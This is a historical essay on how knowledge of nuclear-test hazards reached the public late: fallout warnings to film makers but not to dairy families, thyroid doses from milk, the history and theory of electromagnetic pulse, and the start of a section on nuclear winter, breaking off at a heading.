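The AEC had no system for measuring distant fallout when it started testing in Nevada in January 1951. Snow brought debris from the first test down on Rochester, New York, where Kodak's Geiger counters registered 25 times the normal level. Kodak called Merril Eisenbud, who ran the AEC's Health and Safety Laboratory in New York City. In an interview in the Department of Energy's *Oral Histories*, he recalled being amazed that nobody was monitoring, which he blamed on "plain stupidity". His staff had contractors collect snow across the Northeast, and they had a map of the fallout four days after it came down.

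Kodak threatened to sue. *Let Them Drink Milk* (Ortmeyer and Makhijani, 1997) shows from AEC records that the agency then promised the company advance information on tests, including where it expected fallout. The agency extended the arrangement to the whole photographic industry. Secret information went to a technical committee whose members had security clearances, and the rest went to William Babbitt, the secretary of the manufacturers' association.

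The film makers were not always satisfied with the AEC's fallout warnings. Eisenbud (1954), in *Cooperation with the Photographic Industry*, told his superiors in May 1954 that Babbitt was "unhappy" and had good reason to be. During the Nevada tests of 1953, the AEC had contacted the companies every day after each explosion, including weekends, to forecast where the cloud would go and where rain might bring it down. During the Pacific tests of 1954, which included Bravo, it mostly sent warnings after the contamination had begun. Because the AEC had estimated that the tests would last until the end of June, one maker of photographic paper decided not to wait for them to finish and started production just before contaminated rain fell. The tests ended within about a week. Another company had to shut down twice because of radioactive water when the AEC had told it to expect no significant fallout.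 Kodak alone put its measurable losses since 1951 at $276,701.

Dairy farmers and parents got no such forecasts. Wald (1997), in *U.S. Warned Film Plants, Not Public, About Nuclear Fallout*, reported that manufacturers could put suspect materials aside for a few months until the iodine decayed. With similar forecasts, farmers could have fed their cows stored hay, and families could have switched to powdered milk for a few weeks.

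The AEC described the arrangement in a public report in January 1957, though in 1997 Senator Tom Harkin of Iowa treated the contrast as a deliberate choice to protect film over children. Eisenbud said that nobody was concerned about effects on people, except close to the explosions, because until 1956 or 1957 he and his colleagues believed that radiation below some threshold did not cause cancer. John Gofman, a physician and chemist who later founded the biomedical division at Livermore, gave a similar explanation in the Department of Energy's *Oral History of Dr. John W. Gofman, M.D., Ph.D* (1995). The AEC's medical leaders came from radiology, where doctors had for decades treated babies' supposedly enlarged thymus glands with 200 to 400 rads (the rad is a unit of absorbed radiation) and seen no harm within a year. But in 1950 two New York doctors had reported that about a third of a group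 of children with thyroid cancer had received this treatment as babies. The people in charge of safety did not act on that evidence. Damage to film, by contrast, showed up in two weeks, and the company that owned the film could sue.

### Was the danger from milk clear by 1953?

When Ortmeyer and Makhijani's article appeared, the Las Vegas Sun reported that it was clear by 1953 that fallout could reach people through milk. The strongest evidence comes from St. George, a town in southwestern Utah. On May 19, 1953, a nuclear test called Harry dropped heavy fallout on the farmland that supplied the town's milk. According to *Monitoring of Cow's Milk for Fresh Fission Products Following an Atomic Detonation* (Johnson, McClelland and Skillern, 1953), an initially classified Los Alamos report, the monitors had no standard method for testing milk and no limit to compare it with. They also decided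 not to question farmers closely about their cows and milking, because that would reveal their concern and alarm "an already-worried community". They mostly bought bottled milk in shops, although many local families kept a cow or bought milk from a neighbor who did.

Johnson and colleagues found radioactivity in the milk, and from how it faded they inferred that it had probably passed through the cows rather than fallen into the pails. This was close to right. They then judged the milk safe by comparing it with a proposed emergency limit for mixed radioactive material in drinking water, although by their own figures the first sample exceeded even that limit by about 13 percent.

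Johnson and colleagues' method may also have removed any radioactive iodine before they measured their samples. They first boiled each sample down several times in concentrated nitric acid. Morgan Seal, a fallout monitor with the Public Health Service, said in 1980 that treating milk with oxidizing acids removed all the iodine. Johnson and colleagues tested whether their procedure lost radioactivity, and recovered more than 96 percent. But they had made the test solution by ashing a contaminated filter, so any iodine in it had probably escaped before the test.

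Other researchers soon came closer. In 1953 biologists at Hanford, the AEC's plutonium plant in Washington State, fed radioactive iodine to sheep, measured it in their milk and suggested that dairy products would contain it too. In 1954 Lester Van Middlesworth, a physiologist in Tennessee, reported in a trade journal that the thyroids of local animals contained iodine from nuclear tests. The same year, a British dairy scientist warned that cows grazing near a reactor accident could produce dangerous milk. At a United Nations conference in 1955, three Hanford scientists publicly argued that the permitted level of iodine-131 in air was about 10,000 times too high where animals grazed. After a fire at Britain's Windscale reactor in 1957, British officials had farmers throw away the milk from about 200 square miles.

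In 1953 it was a little too early to expect people to understand the danger from fallout in food. The AEC's public report that January contained a mistaken account of strontium, and its team in Utah that spring was still working out how to test milk. By 1955, anyone who followed the subject could have understood the danger from iodine, and some of those explaining it worked for an AEC contractor. Secrecy did not keep scientists from learning of the danger, but they lacked measurements because nobody systematically tested milk for iodine during the dirtiest Nevada tests. When the geneticist E. B. Lewis estimated children's thyroid doses for Congress in 1959, he had to use milk samples from 1957 and 1958. His figure of 0.2 to 0.4 rads was still in circulation in 1997. The AEC controlled the test schedule and most of the monitoring, and better data do not exist partly because its staff were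 reluctant to alarm people in St. George.

### Harold Knapp's estimates

In the summer of 1962, radioactive iodine in Utah's milk rose above federal radiation guides after nuclear tests in Nevada. Robert Pendleton, a scientist at the University of Utah, urged the state to act, and its health department recommended moving cows to stored feed and keeping the worst milk off the fresh market. Mays (1966), a colleague of Pendleton's, called this the country's first official attempt to stop people from eating food contaminated by fallout. In September the Federal Radiation Council, whose members included the AEC's chairman, announced that the guides should not be applied to fallout without further study. It argued that even doses many times higher would cause no detectable increase in disease.

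Harold Knapp, who worked in the AEC's Fallout Studies Branch, used the 1962 measurements to ask what had happened in earlier years. His insight was that monitors had nearly always recorded the gamma radiation outdoors, even when they had not tested milk. If he could find the ratio between the two, he could estimate the missing milk levels. Knapp (1963), in *Observed Relations Between the Deposition Level of Fresh Fission Products*, took the gamma reading 24 hours after an explosion as his starting point. For each milliroentgen per hour, he calculated, iodine in fresh milk would peak at between 25,000 and about 93,000 picocuries per liter. He then converted the iodine to a dose:

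dose in rads ≈ 0.000171 × L × T × f × I₀ ÷ M

Here L is the liters of milk a child drinks each day, T is the number of days the iodine in the milk takes to fall by half, f is the fraction of the iodine consumed that reaches the thyroid, and M is the weight of the thyroid in grams. I₀ is a starting level in picocuries per liter, about a third higher than the measured peak. If a baby with a 2-gram thyroid drank a liter a day, with a half-time of five days and 30 percent uptake, milk that peaked at 200,000 picocuries per liter would give a dose of about 34 rads. Knapp believed that some milk east of Salt Lake City had reached that level in 1962. The official monitors' highest reading after the same test was 9,000 picocuries per liter.

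Knapp estimated a dose of 76 to 380 rads for St. George after Harry, and raised this to 120 to 440 in a later version. He also calculated that a child's thyroid could get 50 to 250 times as much radiation from milk as from the gamma rays outside. A monitor with a gamma meter could therefore honestly report that a place was safe while children there were getting a large dose from milk. Knapp recommended giving university scientists such as Pendleton more notice of tests, which Kodak had been getting for more than a decade.

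Knapp had sent a first report to Charles Dunham, the AEC's director of biology and medicine, with a memorandum marked for official use only (*Harold Knapp memorandum to Charles L. Dunham, September 13, 1962*). The argument over publishing his work lasted into the following summer. Gordon Dunning, of the AEC's operational safety division, wrote 18 pages of comments in June 1963, and his director endorsed all of them. Knapp, who had since left for a research institute at the Pentagon, replied within two weeks. One serious objection to his method was that fallout is patchy. Gamma readings can differ by a factor of five or ten within a few hundred meters, so a single reading is a poor measure of the fallout across a pasture.

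The AEC appointed a five-member review committee that included Gofman. According to The Nation's *John Gofman's Nuclear Courage*, an official at Livermore had asked him to help suppress Knapp's work, telling him that "we can't afford to have him publish that evidence". Gofman went through the analysis with his staff, found it accurate and pressed for its release. The AEC published it with a warning from the committee to treat the specific conclusions with "considerable reservation", a less favorable judgment than Gofman's account suggests.

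Outsiders were reaching similar results. The St. Louis committee independently estimated that infants in St. George received 100 to 700 rads, and Mays estimated 68 by a method he considered less reliable. The AEC's resistance therefore delayed the news by less than a year. Much more time was lost because nobody with the gamma readings made the calculation for nine years after Harry.

Officials continued to worry about publicity. From the summer of 1962, the Public Health Service had to clear its press releases on fallout with the White House. When the Service planned to examine the thyroids of about 2,000 schoolchildren near St. George, Dunning told a superior that trying to stop the study might do the AEC more harm than good (*PHS Studies in Utah*, 1965). He suggested criticizing the study's scientific basis more formally to try to avert a "fallout scare".

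### The National Cancer Institute study of 1997

A 1982 law directed the government to estimate how much iodine-131 Americans had received from the Nevada tests. The National Cancer Institute published its estimates in 1997. Richard Klausner, the institute's director, described the work to senators that October, in a hearing printed as the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *Radioactive Fallout from Nuclear Testing at Nevada Test Site, 1950–60* (1998). The researchers started with old measurements from gummed film that had caught falling dust at stations across the country. They combined these with wind and rain records to estimate how much iodine had landed in each of more than 3,000 counties after each of 90 tests. Then they modeled what cows ate, where the milk went and how much of it people of different ages drank.

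The average thyroid dose from all the tests, across some 160 million people, was about 2 rads. For children it was three to seven times higher, and those who drank a lot of milk in the places with the most fallout may have received 100 rads or more. These estimates were uncertain by at least a factor of three for groups and by more for individuals. The institute estimated that the fallout would cause 10,000 to 75,000 additional cases of thyroid cancer over the lifetimes of the people exposed. It later gave a central estimate of 49,000, with a range from 11,300 to 212,000. These numbers are calculated because nobody can identify which individual cases are additional. Direct evidence from people living near the tests was limited but also suggested an increased risk. A study of about 2,500 children from Utah, Nevada and Arizona, published in 1993, found roughly three times the risk of thyroid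 tumors among the more exposed, based on a small number of cases.

The study took about 14 years, and critics suspected a cover-up. Klausner blamed the complexity of the work, and pointed out that the institute had sent Congress three interim reports and presented papers at public meetings. He conceded that it should have told the public sooner and more clearly. Ortmeyer and Makhijani objected that preliminary doses had been ready four years before, and argued that earlier screening might have saved lives. But an expert panel of the National Academies found no good evidence that routine screening would help, and recommended against it in 1999. People still had a right to know their exposure, whether or not a doctor could do anything about it, and this time no weapons secret prevented the institute from telling them.

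### Later reconstructions and compensation

The institute's study did not cover Trinity, for which there were few distant measurements. In 2023 a team led by Princeton researcher Sébastien Philippe filled part of the gap by modeling the fallout cloud with modern reconstructions of the 1945 weather. They calculated that debris from Trinity reached 46 states, Canada and Mexico within ten days. Their work maps where the material landed but does not by itself give doses or numbers of cancers.

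Congress had begun compensating people in 1990 under the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act. People who had lived in certain counties of Utah, Nevada or Arizona during the tests and later developed a listed cancer could claim $50,000. They did not have to prove that fallout had caused the disease, which in most cases would be impossible. The program expired in June 2024 without ever covering the people who had lived downwind of Trinity.

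Congress revived the compensation program in a budget law that President Trump signed on July 4, 2025. The law raised the payment to $100,000 and extended eligibility to all of Utah, Idaho and New Mexico, so families near Trinity could claim for the first time, 80 years after the test. Applicants have until the end of 2027. The boundaries still do not follow the fallout very closely. Of the five counties with the highest average thyroid doses in the 1997 study, four are in Idaho and now qualify, but the fifth is in Montana, which the law does not cover.

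## Electromagnetic pulse, 1945 to 1981 and after

A nuclear explosion gives off a burst of radio-frequency energy, called an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), that can damage electrical equipment. When a bomb explodes near the ground, most of the equipment at risk is also within reach of the blast. When it explodes above the atmosphere, the pulse can cover much of a continent while people below feel nothing. Physicists expected some kind of pulse from the first test in 1945, but they did not correctly explain the high-altitude pulse until 1963, and few people outside military research paid attention to it before 1981. Researchers had explained the danger of iodine in milk in open journals years before the AEC acted on it, but the measurements needed to understand EMP were almost all secret, and one of the best physicists in the program got the theory badly wrong.

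### How a high explosion makes a pulse

The pulse begins with gamma rays, a penetrating radiation that leaves the bomb in the first instant. Samuel Glasstone and Philip Dolan described the process in *The Electromagnetic Pulse and Its Effects*, a chapter in the 1977 edition of the US government's handbook on nuclear weapons. Gamma rays knock electrons out of the atoms in the air, and the electrons fly outward, leaving the heavier, positively charged atoms behind. Because the ground blocks some of this movement, or because the air is thinner above than below, the resulting current is uneven and sends out radio waves. If the current were the same in all directions, no pulse would escape. In a low-altitude explosion this is the main source of the pulse, which weakens quickly with distance.

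When a bomb explodes at high altitude, by contrast, the gamma rays heading down pass through almost empty space until they meet air thick enough to stop them, in a layer that can extend for hundreds of miles. There they knock electrons loose, mostly in the direction the rays were already traveling. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which makes them give off radio waves. Each electron contributes very little, but the gamma rays arrive together in a thin shell moving at the speed of light, so vast numbers of electrons turn almost in step and their waves add up. The resulting pulse lasts less than a millionth of a second and reaches the ground everywhere within sight of the explosion. Wires and other metal objects pick it up like antennas, and longer ones usually collect more. Glasstone and Dolan judged the pulse no more harmful to people than distant lightning, except to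 someone touching a long conductor.

A much slower disturbance follows as the explosion distorts the Earth's magnetic field. It lasts for a minute or more and resembles the effect of a solar storm. Physicists study the fast and slow parts separately, and the government has released much better data on the slow part.

### From Trinity to Bethe's theory

Before the Trinity test in July 1945, the physicist Enrico Fermi calculated that the electrical effect nearby would be like a large bolt of lightning. The scientists shielded all their signal cables, many of them twice, but still lost many records because stray signals overwhelmed the recorders. *EMP History*, a page on the electrical engineer Jerry Emanuelson's website, quotes this account from the test's official technical history. Instruments also failed at British tests in 1952 and 1953, and the British called the cause "radioflash".

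American equipment also failed unexpectedly in the early 1950s. The Army measured the pulses at the 1953 Nevada tests and printed the results in 225 numbered copies of the Signal Corps Engineering Laboratories' *Measurements and Analysis of Electromagnetic Radiation from Nuclear Detonations* (1956). But most people who encountered EMP were trying to record something else and saw it as a nuisance. Baum, an engineer who joined the Air Force's EMP work in 1963, recalled in his memoir *Reminiscences of High-Power Electromagnetics* (2007) that physicists soon identified the moving electrons as the source. They had no reliable way to calculate how strong the pulse would be.

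In 1957 Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos during the war, wrote a classified paper on the effects of high-altitude nuclear explosions. According to Emanuelson, Bethe extended what physicists knew about explosions in the lower atmosphere, and his estimate of the pulse was too low by a factor of more than a thousand. If so, he had not accounted for how electrons turn in the Earth's magnetic field, which is the main source of the high-altitude pulse.

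The factor of a thousand is hard to confirm because, by Emanuelson's account, Bethe's paper is still secret. Other evidence suggests that the pulse was underestimated, but not by how much. Boatman (2022), in the American Physical Society newspaper article *Sixty Years After, Physicists Model Electromagnetic Pulse of a Once-Secret Nuclear Test*, reported that the pulse from a 1962 explosion was far larger than physicists had theorized, but did not mention Bethe. Baum wrote that the lack of reliable calculations caused measurement problems at the tests, as one would expect if crews had set their instruments for a much weaker signal.

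A related paper by Bethe, *Detection of High Altitude Tests*, has been released in part. Written shortly before the high-altitude tests of 1958, it lists the effects that observers on the ground or in satellites might use to detect another country's secret tests. The electromagnetic signal is first on the list, but censors deleted the paragraph about it. In the introduction, Bethe warned that some of his predictions were estimates rather than proper calculations, and that readers should treat all of them with caution until tests confirmed them. He also asked for more tests, because the crews had not had enough time to prepare their instruments. Given his warnings, the more serious mistake was that others kept trusting his theory after a measurement had contradicted it.

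### The Yucca reading

On April 28, 1958, the aircraft carrier *Boxer* released a helium balloon carrying a small nuclear weapon over the Pacific. The test, code-named Yucca, gave the United States its first recording of a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. Crews had set up instruments on two islands, Kusaie and Wotho. Every instrument on Kusaie recorded the pulse. The camera shutters on Wotho failed, so nothing was recorded there, but crews estimated from the Kusaie data that the signal would have exceeded the scale by a factor of about five.

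The preliminary report on the tests, which Emanuelson quotes, called the result "radically different from that expected". The signal first swung positive instead of negative, it contained much higher frequencies than usual, and the wave was horizontal when everyone had expected a vertical one. These differences were signs that something other than the low-altitude process had produced it. The report suggested that the great height might have given the higher frequencies an easier path to the instruments. According to Emanuelson, the scientists then mostly ignored the reading because it did not fit the accepted theory.

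The first evidence of the high-altitude pulse dates from April 1958, and the correct explanation came five years later. Secrecy and a lack of data both contributed to the delay. Two much larger explosions that summer, Teak and Orange, might have confirmed the Yucca reading, but the crews apparently failed to get a usable record of the fast pulse from either one. That autumn the United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing by informal agreement, and the Americans did not try another high-altitude explosion until 1962. For nearly four years, anyone who doubted Bethe's theory had only one odd recording, made on one island, and could not expect to get another.

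Physicists without clearances did no better in those years. In December 1958 the Soviet physicist Aleksandr Kompaneets published one of the first open papers on the pulse from a nuclear explosion. Many readers who could not see the secret measurements assumed that his theory was accurate. In 1964 Victor Gilinsky of the RAND Corporation pointed out several significant errors in it.

Nobody showed the Yucca recording to a wider range of physicists, who might have been able to explain it. Astronomers already knew that electrons turning in a magnetic field give off radio waves, and the horizontal signal could have reminded one of them of this. Longmire (1986), in *Justification and Verification of High-Altitude EMP Theory*, wrote that the pulse could be understood with ideas familiar to all physicists and electrical engineers. But many people at the weapons laboratories knew those ideas too,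 so it is plausible, but not certain, that an outsider would have found the answer sooner.

### Starfish Prime and the streetlights

At 11 p.m. Honolulu time on July 8, 1962, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb about 250 miles above the Pacific near Johnston Island. The test, called Starfish Prime, lit up the sky over Hawaii, roughly 900 miles away. The next day's *Honolulu Advertiser* reported that callers had told police that streetlights on two streets went out at the instant of the explosion. On July 28 the *Honolulu Star-Bulletin* quoted a city official who blamed the bomb for blown fuses in nine areas. People in Honolulu could read about a probable case of EMP damage within a day, before anyone at Los Alamos understood the pulse.

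The extent of the damage came into dispute more than twenty years later. Glasstone and Dolan called the failure of 30 strings of streetlights one of the best authenticated cases of EMP damage, and added that hundreds of burglar alarms had reportedly gone off and many circuit breakers had opened. They gave no source for any of this. In *Effect of the Fast Nuclear Electromagnetic Pulse on the Electric Power Grid*, Rabinowitz, a physicist at the Electric Power Research Institute, the American utilities' research body, thought the story greatly exaggerated. He counted between 10 and 30 strings, or 1 to 3 percent of the lights, in an antiquated system that often failed on its own. The power company had reported no open circuit breakers. The streetlights were not mentioned at a Senate hearing a year after the test, where another explanation was suggested for the burglar alarms.

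The most careful investigation is *Did High-Altitude EMP Cause the Hawaiian Streetlight Incident?* (Vittitoe, 1989), a report from Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. By then the city had thrown away its repair records and replaced most of the lights, so Vittitoe relied on newspapers, a surviving drawing of one circuit, and interviews that John Mattox of Stanford had done with a streetlight foreman and an engineer. Mattox had learned that a severe storm typically knocked out about four strings, so losing 30 at once was well outside the city's experience. Vittitoe calculated that the pulse would have been just strong enough to blow the fuse in the circuit shown in the drawing, which would explain why only about 1 percent of the lights went out.

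His result makes it likely that the pulse put out the streetlights, but it also supports part of Rabinowitz's case. The damage in Hawaii was small, and workers repaired it easily. In a chapter for a Los Alamos review, the physicist John Malik listed a few other failures, including a probable one at a microwave relay station on Kauai, but found no increase in radio or television repairs. An observer in Honolulu in the summer of 1962 could reasonably have concluded that EMP was a minor problem.

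Soviet ships had watched Starfish from near Johnston Island and from the far end of the same magnetic field lines, near Samoa. Three Soviet high-altitude explosions followed on October 22, October 28 and November 1 over Kazakhstan, where the pulse reached power and telephone lines on land. Engineers could have learned much more about the danger to ordinary equipment from the Kazakhstan records than from 30 strings of streetlights, but the Soviet government kept the records secret for decades. Baum wrote that his American colleagues learned about the failures there from a paper published in 1998. Little is known about how Soviet physicists came to understand the pulse, though Emanuelson sees signs that it took them a long time too.

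### Longmire's explanation, 1963

After Starfish, the Americans ran several more high-altitude tests and obtained good recordings of the fast pulse from two of them, in late October and early November 1962. The following year Conrad Longmire, a theorist at Los Alamos, saw the recordings and quickly worked out that the electrons were turning together in the Earth's magnetic field. His colleagues strongly disagreed at first, but within days he persuaded the senior physicists at the laboratory. Over the next few months, audiences elsewhere objected too, and many accepted the theory only after doing the calculations their own way. Emanuelson takes this account from a memoir Longmire published in 2004, so it is largely Longmire's own version.

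The new recordings agreed with the Yucca reading, which scientists now recognized as correct. Longmire had worked at Los Alamos for years and had a clearance, so secrecy alone had not kept him from the problem. It is unclear whether he had seen the Yucca reading before 1963. Need-to-know rules may have kept this best clue from him, or he may have seen it and, like others, not understood it until he had better recordings. Either way, the new data led to an answer very quickly, which suggests that bad luck with instruments and the halt in testing account for a good part of the five-year delay.

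The military began acting on the new theory almost immediately. Longmire gave classified lectures at the Air Force Weapons Laboratory in New Mexico, where Baum, newly arrived from graduate school, proofread the written versions. In 1964 the laboratory started converting a test facility to expose missiles to an artificial pulse. Larger facilities followed, including a wooden platform for whole aircraft that Baum thought might be the largest wooden structure in the world. The Air Force found weaknesses in its missiles and corrected them. In 2007 Baum still hoped the government would declassify Longmire's original papers.

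### The radiation belt

Starfish had another effect that surprised its planners. Some of the radioactive debris shot upward and gave off electrons, which the Earth's magnetic field trapped in a belt around the planet. The planners had reason to expect a belt, because the United States had made weak ones in 1958 in three secret tests called Argus and had published the results a year later. *United States High-Altitude Test Experiences* (Hoerlin, 1976), the Los Alamos review that includes Malik's chapter, reports that they did not expect one so intense or long-lasting. The Argus belts had faded within weeks, while about a tenth of the electrons from Starfish remained after a year.

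The electrons damaged the solar cells that powered satellites. Ariel, a joint British and American satellite, was working only intermittently four days after the explosion, and two American satellites, Transit 4B and Traac, had stopped transmitting by mid-August. Hoerlin counted three damaged satellites, and Boatman at least a third of the 24 then in orbit. Conrad, Gurtman and colleagues (2010) attributed the early loss of several satellites to the belt in *Collateral Damage to Satellites from an EMP Attack*, a report for the Defense Department.

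Scientists began arguing about the belt in public within weeks. The government had announced the time, height and size of the explosion beforehand, although some of the measurements stayed secret. Telstar, a Bell Laboratories communications satellite, went up the day after the test with instruments that could measure the electrons. In September, Bell's scientists claimed that more than half of the electrons from the debris had ended up in the belt. Other groups, with satellites in different orbits, disagreed. By 1966 they had resolved most of their differences, and the true share turned out to be about 5 percent. The first published estimate was at least ten times too high, but other people had the data to correct it, whereas few could have checked Bethe's.

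The complaints also changed policy. In May 1962, before the test, the British radio astronomer Bernard Lovell had urged the Americans to carry out such projects only by international agreement. He later wrote that the explosion had "enormously confused" the study of the natural radiation belts. James Webb, the head of NASA, took the matter to President Kennedy's science adviser and reportedly to Kennedy himself. The government restricted later tests to lower altitudes and canceled one that Los Alamos had planned for more than 800 miles up. Hoerlin called this reaction "highly emotional", because the canceled explosion was small and would have added less than 1 percent to the belt.

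Officials were more open about the belt than about the pulse, but the two effects also differed in how easily outsiders could study them. Anyone who could get an instrument into orbit could measure the belt for months afterward. The fast pulse lasted less than a microsecond, and only people who had prepared to record it had any data. The groups harmed by the belt also owned expensive satellites, knew how to trace the damage and could get the president's attention. They were in much the same position as Kodak with its fogged film, whereas the city of Honolulu had its fuses repaired and did not have those advantages.

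The belts remained hard to predict even though physicists debated them openly. In 2010, Conrad and colleagues still thought that forecasts of satellite damage, especially from trapped electrons, could be wrong by a factor of 10 to 100. Nobody had set off another such explosion since 1962, and physicists could learn only so much from the old data.

### Published in 1964, noticed in 1981

The government did not keep the theory of EMP secret for long. Karzas and Latter (1964) gave formulas for how far away an observer could detect the signal that the Earth's magnetic field helps produce, in an open RAND report titled *Detection of the Electromagnetic Radiation from Nuclear Explosions in Space*. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere and in space, and detecting the pulse was one way to catch a country that cheated. Baum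 recalled that American officials needed to discuss this with the Soviets, and reasoned that if they told the Soviets, they might as well tell everybody.

A physicist who read Karzas and Latter could have worked out that a signal strong enough to detect at a great distance might also damage equipment. But their report was about detecting explosions, and engineers at power or telephone companies had little reason to read it. Professional habit kept these engineers from the basic physics, which was available to anyone who thought to ask for it.

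More information came out over the next fourteen years. In 1964 Ralph Partridge, a Los Alamos scientist, started a series of informal research notes so that American and British specialists could exchange ideas before formal publication. Gardner and Gardner's *History of the EMP Note Series* treats these notes as an example of military research gradually moving into the public domain. The Army Nuclear Agency wrote *The Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP)* (1974) for military instructors and staff officers, but the Army approved it for unlimited public release. The 1977 handbook had a full chapter on EMP, which warned that one high-altitude explosion could affect almost the entire country. In 1978 Baum organized an open conference in New Mexico, and two engineering journals published a special issue on the subject. The speakers had to leave out weapon design and the effects on actual military systems.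 Baum and his colleagues had a military reason for being open, because they wanted the Soviets to know that the United States was protecting its missiles.

Even so, EMP attracted little notice outside these circles until William Broad, a journalist at *Science*, published three articles in May and June of 1981. The first, *Nuclear pulse. I* (1981), described the Hawaiian streetlights and explained why nobody had been very worried in 1962. Most communications equipment then used vacuum tubes and electromechanical parts, which Broad reported were about ten million times more resistant to EMP than integrated circuits. An article in The Space Review later put the figure at about a million. By either estimate, much of the danger to civilian life arose after the tests, as companies replaced their equipment with transistors and chips.

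Glasstone and Dolan gave a much earlier date. They wrote that the possible vulnerability of various civilian and military systems was recognized around 1960, but did not say by whom. If their date is right, some people in the weapons program were worried about civilian equipment two or three years before Longmire found the correct explanation. That is believable, since instruments had been failing at tests for a decade, and people could suspect a danger without knowing its size. The date does not show that a telephone company or a hospital had heard about the problem.

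The date of public recognition therefore depends on whether recognition means that people could have learned of the danger or that they actually did. They could read the theory in 1964, an official warning about civilian equipment by 1977 at the latest, and coverage in a widely read journal in 1981. Classification explains little of the delay after 1964. Specialists were allowed to publish a good deal and did, but they wrote mostly for each other, and the equipment that made their work important to everyone else was still coming into use.

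### Rabinowitz, Longmire and the secret test data

Broad's articles made EMP a public issue, but some scientists thought the alarm was overdone. In a 1987 paper in an engineering journal, Rabinowitz concluded that the pulse would do no more harm to the power grid than lightning and solar storms already do. Besides the evidence from Hawaii, he pointed out that lightning is much more violent where it strikes and that power companies had long experience in protecting their lines from it. He also argued that the pulse could not be as strong as planners assumed. He calculated that if the standard figure for its strength applied across the whole country, the pulse would contain about six times the energy of the gamma rays that produced it.

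His other main argument was that the electrons' combined output would be far too small to match the standard pulse if each one radiated on its own. To match it, an enormous number of electrons would have to radiate in step, as the atoms in a laser do, which Rabinowitz thought "highly unlikely in an uncontrolled environment". He also expected the air to absorb much of the pulse once the radiation had made it conductive.

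Longmire had already answered some of these points in June 1986, in a report for Livermore that did not name the doubters. By then he worked for a private contractor. He complained that some critics implied EMP specialists were exaggerating the danger to keep their jobs, and said that disparaging EMP had itself become an occupation in some quarters. He explained that the electrons move together because the same thin shell of gamma rays sets them in motion. Even a small volume of air contains so many that they can be treated as a smooth electric current, as engineers do when they design a radio transmitter. In a simple example, he added up the waves from individual electrons and got exactly the same answer as he did by treating them as a current. He agreed that conductive air weakens the pulse, and his theory accounted for this.

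Longmire had the stronger argument about electrons moving in step, and his theory is still the standard one. Emanuelson thinks the skeptics' main mistake was failing to appreciate that the electrons do this. Rabinowitz's energy calculation was partly a response to a careless assumption, common in the press and in some technical papers, that the pulse would be at full strength from coast to coast. Even a perfect theory of the pulse would not have been enough to predict how many parts of the grid would fail.

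The 1962 recordings were the best evidence for the theory. Longmire wrote that he had compared his calculations with them, but he put the comparison in a classified companion report. Readers without a clearance could therefore follow his mathematics but not check the comparison. He had tried to make the test fair by having Los Alamos supply the gamma-ray figures, his own company calculate the pulse, and a different contractor compare the result with the recordings. According to Longmire, the agreement gave important support to the theory.

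Secrecy probably did more harm here than at any time since Yucca. Skeptics could not see the data most likely to change their minds, and the people who could see it often worked for organizations that were paid to study EMP. The government may have had good reason to withhold the recordings, because a detailed record of the pulse could reveal something about the bomb. But a panel of outside physicists with clearances could have examined the comparison and published its verdict without releasing the raw data. Vittitoe wrote in 1989 that predictions still ranged from severe destruction to no damage, and that convincing analyses at either extreme were rare.

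### Newer data and the power grid

Palmer Dyal published some of the Starfish measurements in 2006. He had led the magnetic field recordings made from small rockets launched alongside the bomb, and had kept the tapes in a box in his garage for four decades. In the early 2000s a Defense Department agency asked him to analyze them. Boatman described the results as the first publicly shared magnetic field data from a once-classified high-altitude nuclear explosion. The delay was partly due to classification, but also because nobody had asked for the tapes.

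In 2022 physicists at Livermore presented a three-dimensional computer model that reproduced Dyal's measurements from basic physics. They had spent four years developing it, and each run took two or three days on a supercomputer with 10,000 processor cores. The model covers only the slow part of the pulse, which can drive currents through long power lines, so it provides no evidence on whether Rabinowitz or Longmire was right about the fast part.

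Official bodies have been more worried about the grid than Rabinowitz was. A commission set up by Congress reported in 2004 that a high-altitude attack could cause widespread, long-lasting damage to unprotected equipment. In 2008 it added that the government and industry could reduce the danger at a modest cost, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and High Power Microwave (HPM) Devices*. The Space Review reports that critics challenged the commission's methods and conclusions.

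In 2019 the Electric Power Research Institute, where Rabinowitz had worked, published a three-year study of the question. It concluded that a single high-altitude explosion could black out a region covering several states but would probably not bring down the grid nationwide. This was less alarming than the commission's warnings but more serious than Rabinowitz's comparison with lightning. That March, President Trump ordered federal agencies to assess which essential services were most vulnerable to EMP, review the existing test data, and identify the gaps in it.

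## Nuclear winter, 1945 to 2026

Nuclear winter is the severe cooling that would follow if smoke from burning cities rose high enough to block sunlight for months or years. Crops could then fail in countries that no bomb had hit. In 1982, 37 years after Hiroshima burned, scientists first estimated how much sunlight the smoke would block. They relied mostly on published science, whereas Longmire had needed secret recordings to explain the electromagnetic pulse. Weapons scientists had missed nuclear winter even though they could read both the published and the secret work.

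### From city fires to a cold summer

The heat from a nuclear explosion over a city can ignite materials kilometers away, and the blast starts more fires by breaking gas lines and scattering burning debris. If there is plenty of fuel and little wind, the fires can merge into a firestorm. Air then rushes in from every side and rises in one strong column, carrying the smoke up with it.

The most important part of the smoke is soot, which is largely black carbon. *Nuclear winter*, a 1985 review for physicists by Levi and Rothman, explained that soot absorbs sunlight strongly but lets most of the heat from the ground escape to space. This is the reverse of the greenhouse effect, so the surface cools. Explosions at ground level also throw up dust, but it mostly scatters sunlight forward, so much of the light still reaches the ground.

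Rain normally washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. Almost no rain forms in the stratosphere, where fine particles can stay for years. Smoke can get there even if the fire is too weak to push it that high, because sunlight heats the soot and the warmed air rises. In one simulation that Levi and Rothman described, 170 million tonnes of smoke started between 2 and 5 kilometers up in July, and some of it rose to between 15 and 25 kilometers. After three weeks, ten times as much smoke was left as in a run where the smoke absorbed no sunlight. When the simulation started in January instead, three times as much was left.

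The height of the smoke also affects how much the ground cools. Levi and Rothman illustrated this with a deliberately crude model of the Earth, whose surface was at 30°C in clear air. A thick layer of smoke below the greenhouse gases cooled the surface to 9°C, because those gases still trapped the heat coming off the smoke. The same layer above the gases cooled it to −39°C. The real Earth would behave less simply, but a small error in the smoke's height can produce a large error in the predicted temperature.

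### How much light gets through

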